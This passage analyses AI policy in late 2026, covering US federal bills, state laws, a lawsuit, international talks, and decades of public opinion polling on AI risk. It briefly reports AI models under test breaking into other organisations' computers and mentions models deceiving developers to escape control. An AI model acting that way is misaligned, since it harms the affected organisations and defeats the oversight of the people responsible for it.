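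Trump then signed an accord he called "morally binding" with AI company leaders and set up a task force named the Super Intelligence Force. Its members adopted a charter on 15 October that gave them 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, noted that the members did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting.

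### Three proposals before Congress

By 4 December there were three serious proposals for a federal law, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require tests of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who does the testing and how much a developer must prove.

The mildest is the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years (pre-emption), according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, still set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state ones. It covered catastrophic risks, which the bill text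 from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

Trahan's November revision of the bill would make federal rules a minimum that states could exceed, and it added AI that improves itself to the catastrophic risks, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Obernolte's name is no longer formally on it. This reversal over four months is better evidence of a political shift than anything politicians said about the incidents. But Democrats also won control of Congress in the November elections, and Trahan had already drawn much criticism over pre-emption, so the incidents only partly explain the reversal. The revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards.

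Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would test the models. This is the licensing that Hibbard and Hughes had asked for, at least at the point of release.

The SAFE AI Act, by the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. This would close a gap in the European proposal of 2021, which did not cover work inside laboratories. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions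 their models took against other people.

The draft would also let the government require companies to limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" or what goes into developing them, and to keep people in charge of the work. Hashim and colleagues read this provision as letting officials forbid fully automated AI research. No earlier federal proposal comes as close to addressing Good's intelligence explosion.

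The weakness of the SAFE AI Act is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Even if Congress passed it on 3 January 2027, the day the new Congress begins, most of its provisions would not apply until July 2028. Some people in the field expected self-improving AI as early as the summer of 2027. In 2003, Hibbard could be content to wait for a breakthrough because he expected a soft takeoff, but the Act's sponsors cannot count on one.

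Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none has become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none had reached the floor. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

California's legislators moved faster, introducing several bills on 7 December, including SB 11, which would impose an outright moratorium. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) examined and endorsed two of the others, AB 1 and SB 27. SB 27, the more aggressive, would limit the share of its computing power a company may use for AI research, set minimum spending on safety, and delay the use of new models in building their successors. Mowshowitz would not have supported a bill like SB 27 a year earlier because he feared officials would carry it out badly, but he changed his mind because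 he thought self-improving AI might be less than a year away.

### The case against the bills

Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, made the case for federal pre-emption of state AI laws in a draft statute of his own. He argued that a growing patchwork of state rules burdens interstate commerce, discourages innovation, makes safety practice inconsistent and does most harm to start-ups and open-source developers. He would have left the states their power over how people use AI, and over fraud, injury and other general matters. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so a single strict state can in effect set the rules for the other forty-nine, whose voters had no say in them.

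The patchwork of state laws was fairly uniform in 2026, however. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with laws on the most advanced models, California, New York and Illinois, all built on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. The federal draft was also weaker than state law on incident reporting. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's list of reportable incidents left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, which state law includes. Congress was also reluctant to override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

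Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Obernolte argued Congress had to keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation", and that his co-sponsor Scott Franklin wanted to cover only the handful of companies at the forefront. Covering only those companies is a reasonable way to protect small firms, but it does not answer the Etzionis' point that slower progress can lead to deaths, since the same companies are also the most likely to find new medicines. Anyone who wants a long halt has to accept that risk and argue that the danger from AI is greater.

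The companies' own position was unclear. Schiff said that the biggest of them were "clamoring for regulation". In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping a dangerous release harder than before. Hashim is a critic who favours strong regulation, but he was able to quote the company's own text.

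Competition with China is the most serious objection. A law that slowed only American companies would let Chinese ones catch up, and nobody would be safer. McGinnis made this argument about rogue states in 2010, and Martin Ford made it about China in 2017. Its strength depends on how long the American lead is and whether Chinese developers can get the chips to close it. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot would need a year or more between major releases, twice as long as before, if it lost all access to Nvidia chips abroad (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). If the sources are right, tighter American chip controls make it safer for the United States to slow down at home. Politicians who support chip controls but oppose safety rules because they think China will win seldom mention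 this.

### A lawsuit, a compact and talks with China

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the threat to humanity.

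The extinction statement of 2023 helps the lawsuit, since chief executives who have said that their product might kill everyone cannot easily call the fear absurd in court. The suit is still unlikely to succeed. Judges are used to compensating for harm and stopping specific wrongs, but here they would have to decide which AI research is too dangerous, without the scientific staff that Posner wanted to give them.

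On 30 November 2026, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office (November 2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British law, according to Business Quarter (December 2026), in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. That order suits a government that fears driving companies abroad, but it also lets the slowest G20 country delay regulation.

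The United States and China also announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents after a summit in September, Axios reported that month. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of agreeing on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement included that agreement.

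An unwritten promise does little as arms control. But McGinnis and many others had considered regulation pointless because they took Chinese or other foreign indifference for granted, and it is now harder to be sure of that indifference. The incident channel may prove the most useful result, because it works even between governments that do not trust each other.

### The proposals of 2003 in December 2026

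Most of the proposals in Hibbard's draft law of May 2003 and related notes now have some counterpart. The table leaves out his requirement that machines aim at human happiness, which nobody has revived.

| Hibbard's proposal in 2003 | Nearest counterpart in December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Special rules above a computing threshold | EU AI Act (10²⁵ operations in training); SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York (10²⁶) | Law |
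| Controls on chips | US export licences, extended in November 2026 to foreign data centres serving Chinese companies | Law, but aimed at China |
| Inspectors embedded in design teams | Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary practice; compulsory under the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill |
| Government approval of each design | Approval before release under the MONITOR Act | Bill |
| International inspection body | None; Britain has proposed a compact | Absent |
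| Broad public movement | Petitions, campaign groups and a lawsuit | Voluntary practice |

The compute thresholds resemble Hibbard's but trigger much weaker requirements. He would have required developers to get permission to run a machine above his limit. A developer that trains a model above the European threshold must assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The American thresholds are ten times the European one.

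California adopted SB 53 in September 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. It counts a model evading its developer's control as one of those risks, so binding law now covered loss of control, twenty-two years after Congress asked officials to consider it. But a company can satisfy most of SB 53 by publishing a plan and following it, even if the plan is poor. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will influence other governments. New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

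Chip controls have become far stricter than anyone expected in 2003, though their aim is now to hold back China. Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). American officials have therefore learned to track chips and their use across borders, which many critics of regulation thought impossible. But American companies may buy as many chips as they can afford, and no law requires the lock that Hibbard wanted in each chip.

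Embedded inspectors are the closest match. Anthropic (October 2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. OpenAI (November 2026) announced similar agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

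These assessors can see far more than an outsider could and can publish unfavourable findings, but they work at the companies' invitation and cannot stop anything. Hibbard's inspectors would have worked for the government and could have withheld a licence. By early December the White House task force had given developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. The deadline puts pressure on companies that have none, though it is not set by statute.

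It is less clear whether the government requires prior approval. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A White House official denied that it approves releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which reprints a CNBC story based on two unnamed people. Both accounts may be true, since a government can control who gets a model first without formally approving its release. Hashim and colleagues thought the MONITOR Act would in effect write the existing practice into law. That would be an improvement even for people who dislike licensing, because a statute, unlike an informal request, can set out criteria and allow appeals.

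No international body can inspect AI developers. Hibbard and Russell mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency as a possible model, and Good had imagined United Nations control as early as 1962. The "Pacing the Frontier" signatories asked for work on the tools such a body would need. That is a sensible place to begin, because inspectors can do little until someone knows how to verify a limit on AI development in another country.

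Hibbard thought none of this would happen without a broad public movement, and he was only partly right. Campaign groups exist, and one of them is in court. But the SL4 list members who trusted researchers more than voters could point out that the largest organised appeal of 2026 came from AI company employees. Several of the people running those companies also signed it, although Hibbard had expected the owners to resist until the public forced them to give way.

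## How public opinion on AI risk changed, 2000 to 2026

Hibbard expected people to demand regulation once machines showed real intelligence and frightened them. Testing this prediction requires knowing what people thought before such machines existed, but hardly anyone had asked them. There is no known representative survey from 2000 to 2009 with a question about whether AI might escape human control.

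### Polls before 2010

Pollsters had asked about computers for decades, but mostly about jobs. In 1965 Louis Harris & Associates asked Americans whether they felt threatened by automation at work, and only 8 per cent said yes, according to Marist Poll's *Time Machine*. The longest early series with the same wording came from the National Science Foundation, which asked eight times between 1983 and 2003 whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminated. The series did not cover the risk of people losing control of machines.

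The Government of Canada (1972) found that 60 per cent of people surveyed saw the computer as an efficient mathematical machine and 16 per cent as an intelligent one. *A survey of attitudes toward computers* reports that, about a decade later, Australians were uneasy about the control that computers could have over their lives.

The most useful early poll question dates from 1987, when the polling firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans what AI would do to society if scientists built it. Thirty-nine per cent expected more harm than good, 20 per cent more good than harm, and 29 per cent about equal amounts. Americans were more suspicious of AI than hopeful about it thirteen years before Joy's essay, when few of them could have used anything called AI.

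AI hardly appears in the many polls about the future taken around the turn of the century. In spring 1999 the Pew Research Center asked 1,546 adults about the next fifty years. More than a third expected the United States to fight a nuclear war, and nearly as many expected an asteroid to hit the Earth. Pew's summary, *Optimism Reigns, Technology Plays Key Role*, mentions neither robots nor AI among the public's fears. That December, 70 per cent of the 1,026 adults in CBS News' *Poll* thought robots that look and act like people would be possible in the twenty-first century. CBS reported whether people approved of cloning, but gave no such figure for robots.

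In March 2002 the data-mining newsletter KDnuggets asked its readers when robots would be smarter than humans. Of 361 voters, 49 per cent said never and 12 per cent said within 25 years, according to KDnuggets' *Poll results* (2002). The voters were self-selected, so the results can't be generalised, but they suggest that many people who worked with data saw no urgency. By 2010 the public was more confident about at least one ability, with 81 per cent of Americans in Mooney's *How America Sees The Future* (2010) saying that computers would definitely or probably be able to hold a conversation by 2050.

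Nanotechnology offers some indirect evidence, because pollsters did ask about the self-replicating machines that Joy had warned about alongside AI. In 2004, researchers at North Carolina State University telephoned more than 1,500 Americans. The Washington Times (2004) reported that 80 per cent were not worried about nanotechnology. The researchers also asked which of five risks was most important to avoid. The Foresight Institute's *U.S. Public Sensible About Nanotechnology* (2004) reports that 32 per cent chose loss of privacy through surveillance, 24 per cent an arms race, and only 12 per cent the uncontrollable spread of self-replicating machines.

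Four years after Joy's essay and two after Crichton's novel, the danger that had made nanotechnology famous came last on the list. The Foresight Institute took this as proof that its balanced message had got through. A simpler explanation is that most people had heard very little about nanotechnology and chose a familiar worry. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology and Public Attitudes* (2005) reported that Americans welcomed the technology but wanted government and industry to be ready to manage its risks, and later polls found much the same attitude toward AI.

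### What newspapers printed

Because there were so few polls, researchers turned to newspapers. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Fast and Horvitz, the chair of the 2009 AAAI panel, collected more than 8,000 paragraphs from the New York Times between 1986 and 2016 that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid three online workers to read each paragraph, rate how optimistic it was about AI, and mark which hopes and fears it expressed from a list that included loss of control.

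Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the period. AI coverage reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s.

The tripling starts from a small base. The workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, about eight a year. Fast and Horvitz counted a mention even if only one worker ticked the box. When they checked that rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. If the rule was no more accurate for loss of control, about forty-five of the 231 mentions were not about it.

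Newspaper coverage is also a poor guide to what readers think. Reporters write about what is new and what famous people say, so one remark by Musk could lead to a dozen articles without changing anyone's mind. Fast and Horvitz quote, for example, the opening of the 2009 story about Horvitz's own panel, whose members mostly thought loss of control unlikely. The share of articles mentioning a fear can therefore rise because more experts are discussing it, even if they dismiss it.

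A direct comparison also shows that the newspaper's coverage was a poor guide to public opinion. Coverage was still mostly optimistic in 2015, but when Monmouth University repeated the 1987 question that year, Americans who expected more harm outnumbered those who expected more good by almost four to one. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of eight countries, notes the same contrast between cheerful newspapers and worried survey answers in Britain, and suggests that one reason is that many people learn about AI from films. In a 2016 CBS survey, only 19 per cent of people had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator*.

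Fast and Horvitz checked their result against posts on Reddit, where mentions of loss of control also rose between 2010 and 2015. This shows the subject had spread beyond reporters, but Reddit users are not representative of the public either.

### European surveys on robots

The European Commission began polling on robots in 2012 through Eurobarometer, its regular opinion survey. More than two thirds of Europeans had a positive view of robots, according to Robohub's *Europeans attitudes towards robots 2012* (2012), although many feared for jobs and wanted robots to be managed carefully. In the next survey, 72 per cent thought robots were good for society because they help people (euRobotics, 2015). Attitudes were still favourable overall but had begun to decline. According to Robohub, 82 per cent of people who had used a robot had a positive view of robots, compared with 60 per cent of those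 who had not.

In 2024 Eurobarometer interviewed 26,415 people about AI at work. *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) reported that 62 per cent viewed robots and AI in the workplace positively. The European Commission's press release, *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025), added that 84 per cent thought AI needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency at work.

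The findings the Commission publicised from these surveys are about work, privacy and usefulness, because the Commission was making policy on those subjects. They are not evidence that Europeans are unafraid of losing control of AI, since a person can be glad of a robot that lifts patients and still dread a superintelligence. The questions also changed, from robots in 2012 to robots and AI in the workplace in 2024, so the fall from "more than two thirds" to 62 per cent does not measure a change in opinion.

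### General worry and the fear of extinction

Monmouth University telephoned 1,005 American adults between 30 March and 2 April 2015 and asked how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Sixteen per cent were very worried and 28 per cent somewhat worried, 44 per cent in all. When Monmouth asked 805 adults the same question in January 2023, the total had risen to 55 per cent and the share who were very worried to 25 per cent.

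The 11-point rise in the worried share is probably real. Monmouth University reported a margin of error of 3.1 points for the earlier poll (2015) and 5.7 points for the later one (2023), but only the later margin allows for the design of the sample. With the same allowance, the 2015 margin would be about 5 points, and the margin on the difference between the two polls would be about 8 points, which is smaller than the rise.

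After 2015, a majority was forming on the question of human survival, but general opinion of AI did not move with it. The share expecting more harm than good was 39 per cent in 1987, 42 per cent in 2015 and 41 per cent in 2023. The hopeful share had halved since 1987, from 20 to 9 per cent, but most of that loss seems to have gone to the middle answer, "about equal amounts".

Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. In November 2021, 37 per cent were more concerned and 18 per cent more excited. A year later the figures had barely changed. In 2023 the concerned share jumped to 52 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), which was updated until January 2024. Roser (2026) reports in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are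 negative than positive* that the share was still 52 per cent in June 2026, when Pew asked 3,488 adults.

General worry about AI has been surprisingly steady since 2023. In those three years AI began to do much of the work of programmers and mathematicians, and AI models under test broke into other organisations' computers, although most of those incidents became public only after Pew's June survey. General worry may have reached its limit, since people who use AI every day have reasons to choose "equally both". More specific fears kept growing. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reports that the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026. The share concerned that AI would end the human race also rose during 2025, according to YouGov (2025).

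The table collects the American questions that pollsters have repeated in the same or nearly the same words.

| Question | Results | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI do society more harm than good, or more good than harm? | 1987: 39% harm, 20% good. 2015: 42% harm, 11% good. 2023: 41% harm, 9% good | Monmouth University |
| Could AI threaten the existence of the human race? (very or somewhat worried) | 2015: 44%. 2023: 55% | Monmouth University |
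| Are you more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life? | 2021: 37% concerned, 18% excited. 2022: 38%, 15%. 2023: 52%, 10%. 2026: 52%, 9% | AI Impacts; Roser |
| Does AI require careful management? (agree) | 2018: 83%. 2023: 91% (partial results) | AI Impacts |
| Will AI reduce the number of job opportunities? | 2025: 56%. 2026: 70% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

Even these series have flaws. In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they were, but it later dropped both the phrase and the explanation. What people understand by the same words can also change. Someone answering in 2015 may have pictured a film robot, while someone answering in 2026 probably thinks of a program they use. The share of Americans who had never heard the term "artificial intelligence" fell from 30 per cent in 2015 to 9 per cent in 2023. Cave and Coughlan's *Scary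 Robots* reports a British survey in which only 42 per cent of people could give a plausible definition of AI.

### How wording moves the figures

Three polls in April 2023 on a proposed six-month pause in AI development show how much the wording of a question can matter. On 3 April, YouGov showed people a message supporting the pause and found 69 per cent in favour and 13 per cent against. Its follow-up on 11 April, with modified questions, found 58 per cent in favour and 23 per cent against. On 14 April, the research group Rethink Priorities showed 2,444 adults arguments on both sides and found 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against.

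Between the first poll and the last, support fell by 18 points, opposition rose by 12, and the undecided share rose by 6. Sampling error accounts for perhaps two or three points of that, and nothing happened in those eleven days that would explain the rest. Most of the difference must come from the wording and from how each pollster chose its sample. Rethink Priorities had set out to repeat YouGov's poll with different wording, so the comparison was partly deliberate. A majority favoured a pause each time, but the ratio of supporters to opponents fell from five to one to two to one, so campaigners and critics could each cite an accurate figure that suited their case.

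Questions about extinction vary even more. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported as its headline result that 73 per cent of Americans in September 2026 were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In another 2026 survey, by YouGov, 41 per cent were concerned that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race. AI is a technology, so anyone who fears that AI will end humanity should also have said yes to YouGov. Much of the difference must come from the verb, since it is much easier to be concerned about what "could potentially" threaten people than about what "will" destroy them.

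The figure is lower still when pollsters ask how likely extinction is. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27 per cent thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Roser takes Quinnipiac's 73 per cent to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to human survival. That is fair if "a risk" means any risk at all, but it would be wrong to report that three quarters of Americans expect AI to kill them.

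Estimates of probability are even less reliable. In March 2023 the firm Public First asked people for the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction within a hundred years. The median answer was 1 per cent, the third lowest of six options. In June Rethink Priorities asked for the chance by 2100, and the median was 15 per cent. People with no settled estimate tend to pick something near the middle of the scale they are shown, so both medians may reflect the scales more than respondents' views about AI.

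The choice of answers also explains an apparent collapse in enthusiasm. In 2017 Gallup and Northeastern University found that 77 per cent of Americans thought AI would have a positive effect on how people work and live. In May 2026 Gallup and Bentley University found only 9 per cent with a positive view, but their survey offered a middle answer, which the earlier one apparently did not. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer in March 2026 and found that 34 per cent expected more good than harm, while 55 per cent expected more harm. Compared with Pew's 9 and 52 per cent, this suggests that many people who would choose a middle answer lean towards optimism when none is offered, though the questions differ too much to be sure.

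Polls have produced different results even when they used the same wording. In the summer of 2023, three pollsters asked whether people agreed with the one-sentence statement on extinction that AI executives had just signed. YouGov found 55 per cent agreement, Rethink Priorities 59 per cent, and the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, 70 per cent. The institute surveyed voters rather than all adults, and also asked them about many other dangers of AI.

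Poll results also depend on who answers. Roser used only polls of randomly chosen people and left out panels that anyone can join. To show the risk of such panels, he cites one in which 20 per cent of young Americans agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, against 3 per cent when Pew asked a random sample. YouGov's panel consists of volunteers, though YouGov weights their answers to match the population, so its polls are probably more reliable for how opinion changed than for how many people held a view at any one time.

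### Support for regulation

Most Americans favoured regulating AI well before any law regulated it. In 2017 the polling firm Morning Consult found that 71 per cent favoured national regulations on AI and 67 per cent favoured international ones. But support was lower for a more concrete proposal. When the Brookings Institution asked 2,021 internet users in June 2018 about a Federal Robotics Commission, which Calo had proposed, only 32 per cent were in favour, 29 per cent were against, and nearly everyone else had no opinion.

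Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the most careful survey of the period, questioning 2,000 Americans online in 2018 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They borrowed a Eurobarometer statement that robots and AI "require careful management", and randomly varied whether people saw it about AI, robots or both. Agreement did not differ measurably between the versions and averaged 82 per cent, compared with 88 per cent in the European Union in 2017, according to GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*. Few people would be likely to disagree with such a mild statement, so the result is weaker evidence of public support for a law than it looks.

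In January 2023, 55 per cent of respondents to a Monmouth poll favoured a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, and 41 per cent were opposed. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked a similar question and found 70 per cent in favour and 21 per cent opposed. GPT-4 was released between the two polls, but the polls also differed in wording, and Monmouth polled by telephone while Rethink Priorities polled online. Nobody can tell how much each of these factors contributed to the difference in results.

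Fear of extinction does not seem to drive this support. In Monmouth's poll, 46 per cent of adults under 35 were worried about human survival, the lowest share of any age group, compared with 61 per cent of people aged 55 and over. Yet 76 per cent of adults under 35 wanted the agency, compared with just under half of those 35 and over. Young people may have wanted protection from more ordinary harms, or may be more comfortable with federal agencies.

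People also give answers that are hard to reconcile. In an April 2023 Ipsos poll, 74 per cent supported requiring AI developers to get licences or certification, which is roughly what Hibbard had proposed. Yet only 38 per cent wanted the government to have a major role in overseeing AI, while 49 per cent preferred a minor one. Compulsory licensing is about as major a role as a government can have short of a ban. Many respondents presumably supported it without considering who would issue the licences.

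In an April 2023 Fox News poll, 76 per cent of registered voters said federal regulation of AI was very or somewhat important, but only 39 per cent had even some confidence that the government could do it properly. Two months later, Ipsos found that 27 per cent trusted the government to regulate AI and 15 per cent trusted companies to develop it responsibly. Many people therefore shared Yudkowsky's low opinion of Congress, although most of them still wanted Congress to act.

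The newest polls show large majorities in favour of some kind of control over AI. Quinnipiac found in 2025 that 69 per cent thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and in September 2026 that 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. A poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, found that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026) and that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

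In May, an Economist/YouGov poll had found 71 per cent saying "too fast", as Tech Newsday reported in *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The lower autumn figure came from a different pollster and a different sample, so it does not show that people had calmed down. In September most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not halt it, according to CBS News's *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Similarly, only 24 per cent of respondents to a Public First poll in March 2023 thought that banning new AI research was a good idea. None of these polls found majority support for Joy's relinquishment.

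### How much voters care

People who want a law on AI may not base their vote on it. In the poll that Jain describes, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of the two issues that mattered most to them, while 25 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not name it.

If 27 per cent of respondents think extinction likely and 25 per cent think so without giving AI priority, the other 2 per cent or so do give it priority. That is around 7 per cent of those who expect extinction. Among everyone else, the share is between 5 and 6 per cent (about 4 of the remaining 73 percentage points). People who think AI will probably wipe out humanity are therefore hardly more likely than others to treat it as a leading political issue, and rounding may account for the whole difference.

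Jain's headline attributes this to people not caring, which is a little harsh. A person may think extinction is likely but distant, or that no politician can prevent it, and worry about the rent in the meantime. A list with only two places also leaves little room for AI. But many people who choose "likely" may not believe it in the way they believe that petrol is expensive. Polls from April 2023 also suggest this. Rethink Priorities found that 71 per cent of people worried only a little or not at all about AI in daily life, while YouGov found that 46 per cent were concerned about AI causing human extinction.

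Zhang and Dafoe also found in 2018 that AI risk was a low priority for the public. Their respondents rated harm from AI over the next ten years as less likely and less damaging than most risks on a list of fifteen global risks that included cyber attacks and extreme weather. The 2026 poll was taken just before the summer's break-ins became widely known, so AI may have become a higher priority for voters since then.

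### Experts, parties and countries

The public is usually more pessimistic about AI than experts are, but on human survival the gap was narrower in 2018 than people often assume. Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans about machines able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. Thirty-four per cent expected such machines to be harmful in the long run, including 12 per cent who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction", and 26 per cent expected them to be good. In an earlier survey, AI researchers gave an extremely bad outcome an average probability of 9 per cent. That figure is not directly comparable with the public's 12 per cent, which is a share of people rather than an average of probabilities. Zhang and Dafoe put both groups on a scale from −2 to 2, where the public averaged −0.17 and the experts 0.08.

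The public also expected these machines much sooner than researchers did. According to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the public's combined answers gave an even chance by 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers, who had a stricter definition. The public's date now looks much better than the researchers', though probably largely by luck. The public's median estimate of the chance by 2028 was 54 per cent, close to the 50 per cent people would choose if they had no idea.

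By 2025, Pew's surveys showed that American adults were increasingly apprehensive about AI, while AI experts were very optimistic. The public feared that AI would weaken basic human abilities and that nobody could really control it. People who work in AI understand the technology better, but they also chose the field and many will profit if it succeeds, so their optimism is not quite independent evidence.

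Quinnipiac's commentator said in September 2026 that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to do harm than about AI itself threatening them. Working in the technology industry does not seem to reassure people much. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 43 per cent of those who had worked in it feared that a technology would end humanity, compared with 41 per cent of everyone else.

In the United States, Democrats and Republicans are closer together on AI than on most subjects, but the gap depends on the question. In Pew's survey of June 2026, 56 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that in September 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called its risks "very serious". Strong wording widens the gap, perhaps because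 a Republican who calls AI very dangerous may seem to be criticising a Republican president.

Democrats appear to have changed sides on AI. In 2018, they supported developing it more than Republicans did, after Zhang and Dafoe controlled for age, education, income and other differences. The parties were further apart on regulation at first. In January 2023, 70 per cent of Democrats and 36 per cent of Republicans supported the federal agency that Monmouth's poll asked about. The 2026 AP-NORC poll found concern about jobs in both parties and little confidence in either party to manage AI.

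Comparisons between countries are less reliable because most of the questions were worded differently. In 2024 Europeans mostly welcomed "robots and AI in the workplace", whereas in 2023, 73 per cent of Americans expected damage to employment and the economy from machines able to "think for themselves". The American wording sounds more like a rival, and less like a helpful tool, than the European wording does. On the one statement that pollsters put to both publics in nearly the same words, about careful management, Europeans were slightly more cautious than Americans, partly because more Americans answered "don't know".

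### Whether opinion moved before policy

Large majorities wanted AI regulated in 2017, but no American law bound the developers of the most advanced models until 2025. Public support is a poor explanation of when governments acted, because it had been high for years while they did almost nothing.

Worry fits the timing a little better. Pew's figures rose in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shown millions of people a machine that could talk, which is roughly what Hibbard had predicted would frighten them. But the open letters from AI researchers and executives appeared in the same months and were heavily publicized, so people may have been frightened by the experts' alarm instead. An annual survey is too infrequent to separate the two causes. One small clue is that Monmouth's January 2023 poll, taken before both GPT-4 and the letters, had already found a majority worried about human survival.

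Congress produced its strongest AI bills in 2026, although Pew's measure of public worry about AI was no higher that June than in 2023. The summer's incidents, appeals by AI companies' own employees and growing fear for jobs are likelier causes than pressure from a more worried public. Public worry explains Europe's AI law even less well. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, two years before the jump in American worry, and surveys over the previous decade had found Europeans mostly favourable to robots.

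Influence also runs the other way, because pollsters ask about whatever is already in the news. YouGov asked people about a six-month pause twelve days after campaigners proposed one. Of the 45 surveys AI Impacts lists, only about ten date from before 2023. When Joy and Hibbard were writing, hardly anyone knew whether the public agreed with them, and a legislator would have had no figure to quote as evidence of public support.

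The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that public opinion allowed politicians to regulate AI but did not make them do it. Politicians feel little pressure from a view held by 80 per cent of voters if only 6 per cent count the issue among their main concerns, especially when the companies on the other side care about little else. Hibbard was right that people would be frightened and would want rules, but he also expected them to insist on those rules, which most were not yet doing in mid-2026.

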